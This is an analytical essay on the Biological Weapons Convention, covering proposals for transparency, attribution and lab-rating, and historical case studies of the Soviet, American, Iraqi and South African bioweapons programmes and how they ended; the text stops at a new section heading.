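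They would improve transparency by modernising the declaration forms and giving the treaty's staff the resources to analyse the answers. They would also reward institutions that volunteer for detailed assessments, for example with faster regulatory review or cheaper insurance. Bertherat and her colleagues would add public evidence, such as scientific papers, company records and satellite images. They don't expect any of these sources to prove that a programme exists, and they think transparency achieves little unless governments also have a way to clear up doubts and investigate serious ones.

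Yassif and colleagues see a gap in attribution between the World Health Organization, which is most comfortable with natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General's investigations, which need a member state to make an allegation. The Secretary-General has used this power three times over chemical weapons and never over biological ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a small permanent UN team that would trace the source of outbreaks of unknown origin. A finding that an outbreak was natural could also calm a country that suspected an attack.

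To hold violators accountable, they want penalties that no single country can veto and a plan, agreed in advance, that matches responses to violations. One model is a partnership of 40 states and the European Union that compiles and shares information on people involved in chemical attacks. Another is the response to the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, when at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats. Russia still denies responsibility and nobody has brought the attackers to justice, so expulsions may be more useful for expressing a norm than for enforcing it.

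Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants officials to talk more about how often bioweapons programmes fail. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy biological weapons were to make. Al-Qaeda was not a state, but the memo suggests a problem with Bentley's proposal that governments emphasise the exceptional horror of biological warfare, since a speech that disgusts some listeners could interest others in the weapons. Condemning the weapons while stressing how badly they work would probably satisfy both scholars.

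A newer proposal tries to get round the difficulty of proving intent. Bijl, Cürük and Ding, in *The INTENT Framework*, suggest rating laboratories instead of accusing governments. NTI's *Introducing the Winners of the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition* (2025) lists their paper as the runner-up, so it isn't the organisation's own policy. Auditors would score each laboratory from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on four indicators:

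- **Technical risk:** whether it holds dangerous agents without good reason or without adequate containment.
- **Executive oversight:** whether its leaders and a safety committee supervise the work.
- **Negligence:** whether it keeps proper records, vets its staff and assesses research that others could misuse.
- **Transparency:** whether it accepts audits and explains what its research is for.

The average would place the laboratory in one of four tiers. Tier 1 means it follows international norms, and Tier 4 means there is strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation. The three think a poor grade would cause less diplomatic trouble than a charge of breaking the treaty. The framework would do little to help trace an attack, and it includes no penalties beyond a possible investigation.

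Bijl and colleagues admit that governments would fear espionage, that laboratories in poorer countries might struggle to meet the standards, and that the BWC has no trained auditors. Averaging the scores is another weakness, because a laboratory with perfect marks on three indicators and the worst possible mark for transparency would get 1.75, close to Tier 2, which they describe as probably peaceful. A well-funded weapons laboratory might also have excellent safety procedures, and a secret one would not be on the auditors' list. The scheme looks more useful for reassuring neighbours than for catching a state determined to cheat.

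### Does a norm restrain only those who care about it?

The main objection is that a norm restrains only governments that care about their reputation, and those are not the dangerous ones. Realist scholars, who think states put their own survival and interests first, expect a government to break a taboo once doing so serves those interests. Iklé's doubts about world opinion support this objection.

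Bentley replies that even violators behave as if the norm mattered, because they may go to extraordinary lengths to hide their weapons. Hiding them also makes the work slower and clumsier. This shows that breaking the ban has drawbacks, but not that violators share the disgust, since they may only fear sanctions or a rival's response. Governments also kept their programmes secret during the Second World War, when possession was still legal, so some of the hiding is ordinary military caution.

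By driving programmes into hiding, the ban also makes biological weapons much less useful as a deterrent, even to a ruler who feels no shame about having them. Some governments might want them as a "poor man's atomic bomb", to frighten off stronger enemies. But, as Lewis points out, a weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't believe it exists. A government that wanted this benefit would have to reveal its weapons, and then face both the stigma and the penalties. The ban does less to reduce the weapons' value for covert attacks, where secrecy is the attraction.

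The norm can also work without persuading every government. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if it kept 20 mildly interested governments from starting programmes and failed with two ruthless ones, it would still have prevented most of the programmes there would have been.

### Signs that the norm is weakening

In March 2025, on the BWC's fiftieth anniversary, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned against letting this "moral safeguard" erode (UN News, *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’*, 2025). Much of the worry comes from the use of chemical weapons. Austria told a United Nations committee in 2023 that use and threats of use had weakened the taboo against them. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) reports that Russia still uses chloropicrin, a chemical agent, in Ukraine. The chemical treaty has inspectors, so inspections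 alone don't protect a norm if violators go unpunished. But Bentley cautions against assuming that the two taboos are alike, and no state has openly used a biological weapon in these wars.

Arnold and Mauroni also write that China's military is fundamentally rethinking biological warfare. They worry that the US government is losing the people who would notice such changes. Congress ended an annual report on countering these weapons in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee in 2019, and a yearly meeting of technical and policy staff stopped after 2023. They complain that hypothetical AI-designed weapons get the press attention instead.

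Technology could weaken the norm by making the weapons more useful. A paper published by NTI (2025) argues that AI tools and synthetic biology may allow more control over an engineered organism, which would make it more attractive as a weapon. This is a serious danger if governments have held back mainly because the weapons are hard to control, but it matters less if they have held back out of disgust. Ehinger makes a similar argument in *Norms Against Bioweapons Use Are Unraveling*, and adds that fighting around laboratories in Ukraine and Sudan shows the treaty is fracturing. The fighting is weak evidence for that claim, because shelling near a laboratory is dangerous but isn't biological warfare.

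People also disagree about what COVID-19 did to the norm. Bentley thinks it strengthened the taboo by showing everyone what a disease can do, and she cites new American and British strategies that promise to uphold norms. Yassif and colleagues fear that the pandemic's devastation made biological weapons look more attractive. The American and British strategies don't settle the question, because both countries gave up their programmes decades ago. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, judges in *Biological weapons and health security threats* that the anniversaries in 2025 reaffirmed the norm's strength, but that year's BWC meetings ended in procedural deadlock.

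Cross and Klotz expect assassinations and operations against a regime's internal enemies to threaten the norm more than open war does. They cite Carus's judgement that Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa probably used biological agents after 1945, always on a small scale and in secret. The apparent absence of state use since the 1960s therefore holds, at most, for open warfare. Other governments also find small, deniable attacks the easiest to ignore.

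## The Soviet programme, the largest known violation

The Soviet Union was already violating the BWC when it entered into force in 1975. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, but by the late 1960s it was small and out of favour, and most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology had also not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who, with Stalin's backing, had kept genetics out of teaching and research for a generation. The government could have let the programme lapse and complied with the treaty.

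According to Leitenberg's (2014) written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet weapons programme at the very end of 1971, at about the time the UN General Assembly approved the text of the treaty. Earlier that year, Moscow had dropped its objections to a separate treaty on biological weapons and settled the final wording with Washington. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, alongside Britain and the United States.

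The Soviet leadership had already agreed to the expansion when it joined the BWC. The treaty therefore did not hold Moscow back for some years before failing, which makes it harder to argue that a ban buys time.

### A weapons complex with a civilian front

Much of the new research went to Biopreparat, an organisation that the government set up in 1973 and presented as civilian. The cover was convincing because many of its sites did make medicines and veterinary products, some for export. The 15th Directorate of the General Staff funded and supervised Biopreparat. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health and the Academy of Sciences also had their own laboratories in the programme.

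Estimates of the number of sites agree fairly well. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* gives about 50, some of which worked on weapons only part of the time. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports nearly 50 under civilian cover and five more under the military.

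The staff numbers are less reliable. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) gives a total of about 65,000 people, including 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in agriculture. Smithson visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred scientists, but for these figures she relies heavily on Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek is also her main source for a five-year, billion-dollar plan that she says Mikhail Gorbachev approved in 1987. Spread over 65,000 people, that is about $3,000 per person per year. If both figures are roughly right, the plan probably paid for new agents and factories rather than the whole programme.

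Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from former Biopreparat staff, some of whom defected while others stayed in Russia and talked later, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. None of them had the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. The military side was larger and more important, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and remains hidden. Some accounts describe biological warheads on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme with Zilinskas, found no evidence for them.

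Managers in the laboratories revealed the programme's purpose in stages. Smithson describes recruits who thought they were doing basic research on viruses or bacteria. Managers first told those who advanced that their work would help defend the country against an American programme, and only later that it was offensive. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing that he had joined a weapons programme. Many objected privately, but the KGB was watching them and they feared what would happen if they left.

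The cover also deceived foreigners. In October 1986, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences went to Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons with Soviet colleagues. They met at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, according to a summary of the talks, *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences* (1986). Zilinskas quotes a later director of the institute, who names it among the five Soviet Academy institutes that carried out the government's secret decrees on what he calls "biosecurity".

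### Why the leadership cheated

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious biochemist, probably did more than anyone to expand the programme. He knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind and wanted money for genetic engineering, which was just emerging in the West. Former colleagues recalled him saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits that the quotation may be apocryphal. The claim that Ovchinnikov made his case in a memorandum to the Central Committee comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had heard about it from friends but had not read it. But many former weapons scientists separately described Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential backer, and several thought he cared little about the weapons.

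He had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left them to the Defence Ministry. The programme's supporters therefore had strong reasons to push for it, and few people above them were inclined to question its purpose.

There were also strategic arguments for the programme. In the early 1970s the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Zilinskas suggests that planners saw a way to surprise the Americans in a nuclear war or to offset China's enormous population. He based this partly on the guesses of scientists who had never seen a war plan. His suggestion also fits poorly with the weapons the Soviet Union built. Leitenberg writes that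 they could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. And since the programme was secret, it could not deter anyone. The careers and budgets that depended on the programme explain its size better than any known military plan.

Another motive was the belief, held by many Soviet officials, that President Nixon had not really ended the American programme in 1969. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, in which case the suspicion was partly a story they told their subordinates.

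The United States had encouraged that story. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that a secret weapons programme continued. Officials in Washington ended the deception in mid-1971 after learning of it.

How much harm the deception did is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history as saying that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* cites the same book for a milder claim, that the deception may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate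 the treaty. His interviews with former officials support this conclusion, as does the absence of any mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he had seen. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what people believed in 1971.

Zilinskas lists the good prospect of secrecy among the factors behind the decision. In terms of the inequality *B* > *C* + *pL*, the leadership expected *p*, the chance of exposure, to be low. The gain, *B*, went largely to a few scientists and officers whose institutions would grow, so "determined state" is a misleading description. A treaty with inspectors might not have changed Smirnov's mind, but it would have given the sceptics in his ministry a better argument.

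### Sverdlovsk and ten years of suspicion

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace how American agencies assessed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, and the CIA thought the evidence too thin to blame a weapons stockpile. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the evidence strongly suggested an illegal store of agents. Even so, in 1981 an American intelligence working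 group would say only that it was "possible" the Sverdlovsk site still had an active weapons programme.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce the weapons, to look at its evidence. He was not convinced. The agency's information was mostly secondhand, from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were behind the charge about toxins in Laos and Cambodia, which investigators, including Meselson, later found unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson called the contaminated-meat account "completely plausible", and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

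Meselson changed his mind once he could investigate on site. His team visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, saw tissue samples from the victims' autopsies and worked out where people had been when they fell ill. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military compound, the direction in which the wind had blown shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died further along the same line. This is the best evidence about the accident, and none of it relies on defectors' testimony.

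It proved that the official story was false but did not quite prove that the compound was making weapons. Meselson's team thought a gram of spores or less could have caused the deaths, an amount that defensive research could account for. American weapons experts thought the release must have involved pounds of anthrax, and Alibek later said that the compound produced it on an industrial scale.

The work continued despite outside suspicion. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local Communist Party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped, but that the military moved the laboratories to another region. The Soviet Union also built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

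The American government made its suspicions public in 1980, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. No concerted international response followed. The United States had asked for confidential talks between specialists in 1980, without success. Around 1982 its lawyers studied how to bring formal charges, but the Soviet Union would have vetoed any complaint to the Security Council. No one had a right to inspect the compound, which was in a city closed to foreigners. Respected scientists were also offering an innocent explanation, which made the accusation easy to dismiss as Cold War propaganda.

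### A defector, and two years of denials

Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the system from the inside. Britain and the United States already had an impressive amount of intelligence on the programme by the mid-1980s, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), a chapter in the *Verification Yearbook 2002* by the British weapons inspector David Kelly. Kelly writes that it took Pasechnik to make this intelligence credible enough for their leaders to act.

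*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers that record how Soviet officials reacted. The papers came from the files of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, and do not depend on defectors either. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said before. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

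On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested jointly in private. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, so Gorbachev knew something about it by then at the latest. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear, which is a reason for caution about the claim that he approved the plan in 1987. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons," and offered visits to the sites the Americans had named.

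Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior British and American figures quietly pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme, without success. Gorbachev was losing control of his country, his military was lying to him, and Western governments wanted his help on matters such as German reunification. President Bush had not raised the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989.

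The Politburo had begun discussing the programme in November 1986, three years before Pasechnik left. Moscow was then negotiating a ban on chemical weapons that would bring foreign inspectors onto its territory, and the prospect of inspections seems to have prompted the discussion. The plan was to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme. Leitenberg finds that destruction did not begin until late 1989.

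British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after negotiations that had given staff months to clean up. Kelly recounts how officials closed off laboratories on the pretext of quarantine, described test chambers as agricultural equipment and contradicted technicians who had just admitted to working on smallpox. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. In December a Soviet team toured four American sites in return, found rusting equipment from before 1969 and claimed that the United States was keeping a programme in reserve. Alibek took part in these exchanges on the Soviet side and confirmed the deception after he defected.

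### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month. Yeltsin, now leading an independent Russia, told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true and that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had come from a weapons facility. In April he banned the programme by decree. In an interview that spring, he recalled telling Bush, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," and complained that his experts had tried to keep the truth from him. As a new president, Yeltsin had an interest in exposing his predecessors' crimes, but the Katayev papers and the site visits support his main point. Leitenberg gives much of the credit to American pressure, which he says forced Yeltsin to make the admission public.

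Yeltsin broke his promise to dismiss the officers who had run the programme and had advised him to continue it. After more defections, Britain and the United States concluded that some of the work was continuing. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time. By Leitenberg's account, Russia also committed to opening the Defence Ministry's laboratories.

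The first test was a Russian inquiry in November into Pasechnik's old institute. The inquiry found nothing wrong. Kelly notes that the British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on.

Officials then visited four more sites, two in October 1993 and two in January 1994, as a minister later told the UK Parliament. Some of the factories shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and Russia would let the officials into those organisations' premises only if they gave up one of their four visits. The officials still found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production halls built to withstand attack and space for munitions-filling lines. Kelly says the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had reported about the sites but produced no "smoking gun".

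Russia insisted on reciprocal visits. Its inspectors went to a British vaccine company, which handled the visit well, and to two American sites owned by Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that the drug industry's anger over the visits contributed to the American rejection of the BWC inspection protocol in 2001. If so, the effort to expose the Soviet programme made it harder to set up inspections that could detect other violations.

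The talks then got stuck on procedure. Russian negotiators wanted agreed rules before anyone saw a military laboratory, and wanted access to sites in other countries. Leitenberg blames the negotiators for the failure of the talks and Yeltsin for losing interest. Kelly blames a lack of collective resolve, and points out that the last letter, from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, went unanswered. Western aid opened the Biopreparat and agricultural sites and helped convert them to civilian work, but three military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Russia now says that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The US State Department concluded in 2024 that Russia has an offensive programme, according to Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*.

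### What the treaty did to the programme

The BWC neither stopped nor shrank the Soviet programme, but it may have slowed it by adding to the secrecy. Zilinskas thinks officials classified the biological work even more highly than the nuclear work because it was about to become illegal. In 1990, after almost two decades of genetic engineering, the stockpiles still held only traditional strains. But Lysenko had left Soviet biology in a poor state, and secrecy was a Soviet habit long before 1972, so there is no way to tell how much of the delay the treaty caused.

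The BWC certainly gave the programme cover. As a party and a depositary, Moscow could treat every accusation as an attack on disarmament, and its news agency did so in 1980 in an article called "A Germ of Lying". It is less clear whether the treaty also made other governments complacent. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the BWC existed, and its intelligence agencies were suspicious within a year of the Sverdlovsk accident, but they badly underestimated the programme's size until the defections. For most of the 1980s, Western governments suspected a violation but lacked proof that would persuade others and had no procedure for getting it.

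An accident and a few defectors exposed the programme, without help from the treaty's procedures. The treaty became useful afterwards, when Britain and the United States based their protests on it. Even then, the Soviet collapse probably did more to curb the programme. Kelly attributes the conversion of at least one major institute to Russia's economic troubles rather than to arms control.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* puts the length of the violation at more than fifteen years. The case shows that a party to the BWC can run an enormous weapons programme for that long without serious consequences. It is much weaker evidence of how other governments behave, because few have secret cities, dozens of available institutes and a police force able to silence tens of thousands of employees, and people study the Soviet case because it is the worst one known. It also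 does not show that inspectors would have missed the programme, since none had the right to look. The first foreign experts to visit had Pasechnik's information to guide them, and months of cleaning up did not fool them.

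## Iraq, South Africa and the record of all known programmes

As far as anyone outside government knows, only the Soviet Union and the United States ever built biological weapons that could kill on the scale of nuclear ones. Most other programmes were far smaller. In *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (2017), W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University looked at 44 countries that experts had listed as having or seeking the weapons. He concluded that 23 had, probably had or possibly had a programme during that period, 18 never had one, and three considered the idea but did not pursue it.

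Few programmes ran at the same time. There were none in 1920, after Germany's wartime sabotage campaign had ended, and possibly as many as eight in 1990, the century's peak. The BWC had then been in force for 15 years. There might have been more programmes without the treaty, but it did not stop new ones from starting.

Carus looked up the sources behind other experts' published lists and assessed those sources himself. For Libya, he tracked down every source that an earlier dataset had used, including some on defunct websites, and checked what those sources had relied on. He also reviewed several checklists of what a programme involves. One, from SIPRI in 1971, runs from budgets and laboratory research through field tests to production, storage and troop training. Many small programmes never got that far, which is partly why the count has to be qualified with "probably" and "possibly".

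Libya shows how confusing the evidence can be. Other governments accused it of having a bioweapons programme from 1982 onwards, and in December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its programme. But later inspections found nothing to support the allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

Outsiders have both overcounted programmes and missed real ones. Carus cites a *Guardian* headline from September 1991 about eleven countries defying the ban, but his own figure for 1990 is at most eight. In slides from August 2018, he describes most past programmes as short-lived, small and unsophisticated, meant for sabotage, assassination or limited battlefield use. Their size made them hard to find, and many came to light only after they had ended. Any count of today's programmes is therefore probably less reliable than the count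 for 1990.

Some gaps in the historical record will never be filled. According to Carus's *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (2017), governments deliberately destroyed some records and keep others classified, and academics have not studied some of what remains.

### Did the BWC close more than 20 programmes?

Supporters of the treaty sometimes credit it with ending many state programmes. NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025), an explainer for the BWC's anniversary, says that the convention "has driven the dismantling of more than 20 offensive bioweapons programs".

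That can't be right if Carus's count is even roughly correct. Germany, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States had all ended their programmes before the BWC entered into force, which leaves 18 of his 23. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea still have programmes, which leaves 16. Iraq gave up its weapons after losing a war, and South Africa closed its programme as apartheid ended. The treaty could therefore have closed at most about 14, and it closed that many only if every "possible" programme was real, all of them were running in 1975 or began later, and each stopped because of the BWC.

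The figure seems very close to the total number of programmes that have ever existed. It is roughly true that about 20 states that once had programmes no longer do. But most of the middle-sized powers had switched to purely defensive work before they joined the treaty, so they had little left to dismantle under it.

| Country | Started | Ended | Position under the BWC | Likely reason for ending |
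|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1915 | 1918 | Before the treaty | Defeat in war |
| Japan | Early 1930s | 1945 | Before the treaty | Defeat in war |
| Britain | 1940 | Late 1950s | Before the treaty | Nuclear weapons and tight budgets |
| United States | 1942 | 1969 | Before the treaty; party from 1975 | The president judged the weapons unnecessary |
| Soviet Union | 1928 | 1992, officially | Party from 1975 | Defectors, foreign pressure and the collapse of the state |
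| Rhodesia | Mid-1970s | About 1980 | Outside; few governments recognised it as a state | End of white-minority rule |
| South Africa | 1981 | 1993, with loose ends until 1995 | Party from 1975 | End of apartheid and of the war in Angola |
| Iraq | 1983, after a failed attempt in the 1970s | 1991 to 1996 | Signed 1972, ratified 1991 | Defeat in war and UN inspectors |
| China (US assessment; China denies it) | 1950s | Late 1980s or later | Party from 1984 | Unknown |
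| North Korea (US assessment) | By the 1960s | Still running | Party from 1987 | Does not apply |

The BWC was not the main reason any programme in the table ended, though it gave Britain and the United States grounds for pressing Moscow. The table leaves out governments that never started a programme, and a ban might have had the most effect on them.

### The United States: renouncing working weapons

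NTI's *United States Biological Overview* puts American investment in buildings and equipment for the bioweapons programme at more than $40 million between 1942 and March 1945, and its staff at the end of the war at about 4,000. After a short lull, the government expanded the programme again in the 1950s, with new laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a large production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The military at first planned to use the weapons only in retaliation, but later dropped that restriction.

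By the 1960s, American scientists had shown that biological weapons were feasible and could work in battle. President Nixon still gave them up, which contradicts one common explanation for restraint, which is that states give up only useless weapons. He could do so because the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence.

In February 1970 Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons to toxins. The Army destroyed its biological agents between 1971 and 1973, before the treaty required it. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had secretly kept some shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The amount was trivial compared with what the Army had destroyed, but it shows that a government that means to disarm may not know everything its agencies hold.

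In 1968 the United States would have looked about as determined to keep biological weapons as a state can be. It had spent a quarter of a century on them, its armed forces had plans for them, and no treaty barred it from having them. A year later a new president stopped the programme. Such determination can evidently disappear quickly, at least when a country has other weapons to rely on and the people who run the programme can't block the decision.

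### Iraq: outside the treaty, then inside it and lying

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. A country that has only signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have the duties of a party. Iraq did most of its weapons work before it was fully bound, although people often list it among the states that cheated on the BWC.

Iraq tried to develop biological weapons in the 1970s, partly for use against the regime's opponents, but had achieved little by the end of the decade. Smithson traces the revival to June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and Iraq's leaders looked for another strategic weapon. They also believed that Israel had a biological programme. Iraq was at war with Iran, and from 1983 it used chemical weapons to hold back Iranian attacks. Saddam Hussein thought these weapons had won him the war, which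 encouraged him to invest in biological weapons as well.

Iraq had nearly all the signs of determination an outsider could have looked for in advance. It faced enemies it couldn't match by ordinary means, it had no nuclear weapons, and one man made the decisions. It had also shown that it would ignore the Geneva Protocol.

Iraq's programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on it, and a handful of them made the important decisions, chief among them Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. By the mid-1980s managers chose staff more for loyalty to the ruling party than for technical skill. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a rush to produce usable weapons, and by mid-January Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. These would probably have worked badly, and UN inspectors later judged that Iraq was years away from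 mastering the technology.

Saddam named Israeli and Saudi cities as targets and planned to retaliate with biological weapons if the American-led coalition used unconventional weapons. He never used the biological weapons. In 1984 he had told his officers that threatening an enemy with a weapon could achieve more than using it, but Iraq had not announced its biological weapons, which limited their value as a threat.

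#### Four years of inspections

After the war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and longer-range missile programmes and created an inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that it did. The Council also invited Iraq to ratify the BWC, and it did so in June 1991. Iraq was lying about its programme when it joined, as the Soviet Union had been.

In May, Kamel had ordered his staff to destroy the weapons and the bulk agent before inspectors could find them. Because they did this in secret, Iraq later found it much harder to prove that the weapons were gone. The regime also kept its scientists and its main factory, Al Hakam, which it passed off as a pesticide and animal feed plant. That summer the scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done.

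Some inspectors suspected from their first visit that Iraq was lying, but it took them four years to get an admission, even though UNSCOM could go almost anywhere and Iraq needed its approval to get sanctions lifted. Their best evidence came from records of foreign purchases. These showed that Iraq had bought about 40 tons of the nutrient that laboratories use to grow bacteria, supposedly for its health service, but far more than its hospitals could have needed.

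In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had obtained or tried to obtain everything it needed to produce biological agents. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced them but denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel defected to Jordan on 7 August, Iraq admitted to the weapons too and handed over many documents. Smithson credits these admissions mainly to the inspectors' persistence. The dates suggest that persistence led to the first admission, but that Iraq probably made the second because it feared what Kamel might reveal.

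Iraq remained interested in biological weapons. In mid-1995, while inspectors were still in the country, it negotiated to buy large production equipment from a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian arm of the Soviet programme, but the Russian government refused an export licence. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had abandoned its offensive programme by 1996. It labelled 1991 to 1996 "the beginning of the decline" in its history of the programme. So inspectors disarmed a state that had wanted these weapons badly enough to threaten its own scientists with death, which is the best evidence against the claim that nothing can stop a determined state.

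The inspections in Iraq are less encouraging as a model for a treaty. Iraq accepted UNSCOM because it had lost a war and was under sanctions, and no government would agree to such terms in peacetime. The inspectors also failed to convince everyone that they had succeeded. They left in 1998, and the United States went to war in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq still had banned weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), American experts concluded after the invasion that pre-war assessments of Iraq's capabilities had been mostly wrong, though the analysis of Saddam's intentions was probably right. A search that finds nothing cannot fully rule out a weapons programme.

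### South Africa: a small programme inside the treaty

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and started Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological programme, in 1981. Unlike Iraq, it was fully bound by the ban from the start of its programme.

Wouter Basson, an army cardiologist, ran the project through front companies. The main one for biological work was Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria. The official aim was defensive. South African troops were fighting in Angola against Cuban forces with Soviet equipment, and their commanders feared chemical attack. But scientists from the project told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that they had also prepared poisons for killing opponents of apartheid, some hidden in food, drink and cigarettes.

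South Africa built nuclear weapons in the same decade. Having nuclear weapons probably reduces a state's interest in biological ones when it wants a deterrent, but the South African security services wanted to kill particular people without getting caught, and a nuclear bomb is no use for that. Many of the small programmes in Carus's survey had similar purposes, so a theory of restraint based only on deterrence and open war cannot account for them.

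The project lost its purpose as South Africa's wars ended and its political system changed. Namibia became independent in 1990, Cuban troops left Angola in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk was negotiating the end of white rule. De Klerk ordered an end to work on lethal weapons, and after a general's inquiry in late 1992 he forced out a number of officers, including Basson. His government had already dismantled its nuclear weapons. No country took South Africa to the Security Council over its breach of the BWC.

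Britain and the United States intervened privately near the end of the programme because they worried about who might get the knowledge. Basson had been travelling to Libya. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government gave him his army job back, partly to keep an eye on him. In 2002 a court acquitted him of all charges, including murder and fraud.

Most of what the public knows about Project Coast came out because the people who took power had strong reasons to expose their predecessors. The same was true of Boris Yeltsin in Russia, and Iraq's secrets came out after it lost a war. A regime that survives can usually keep its files closed, so the record probably overstates how often programmes end with a regime's collapse. If China or North Korea had quietly closed a programme because of the BWC, outsiders would find it very hard to know.

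### Who stands accused now

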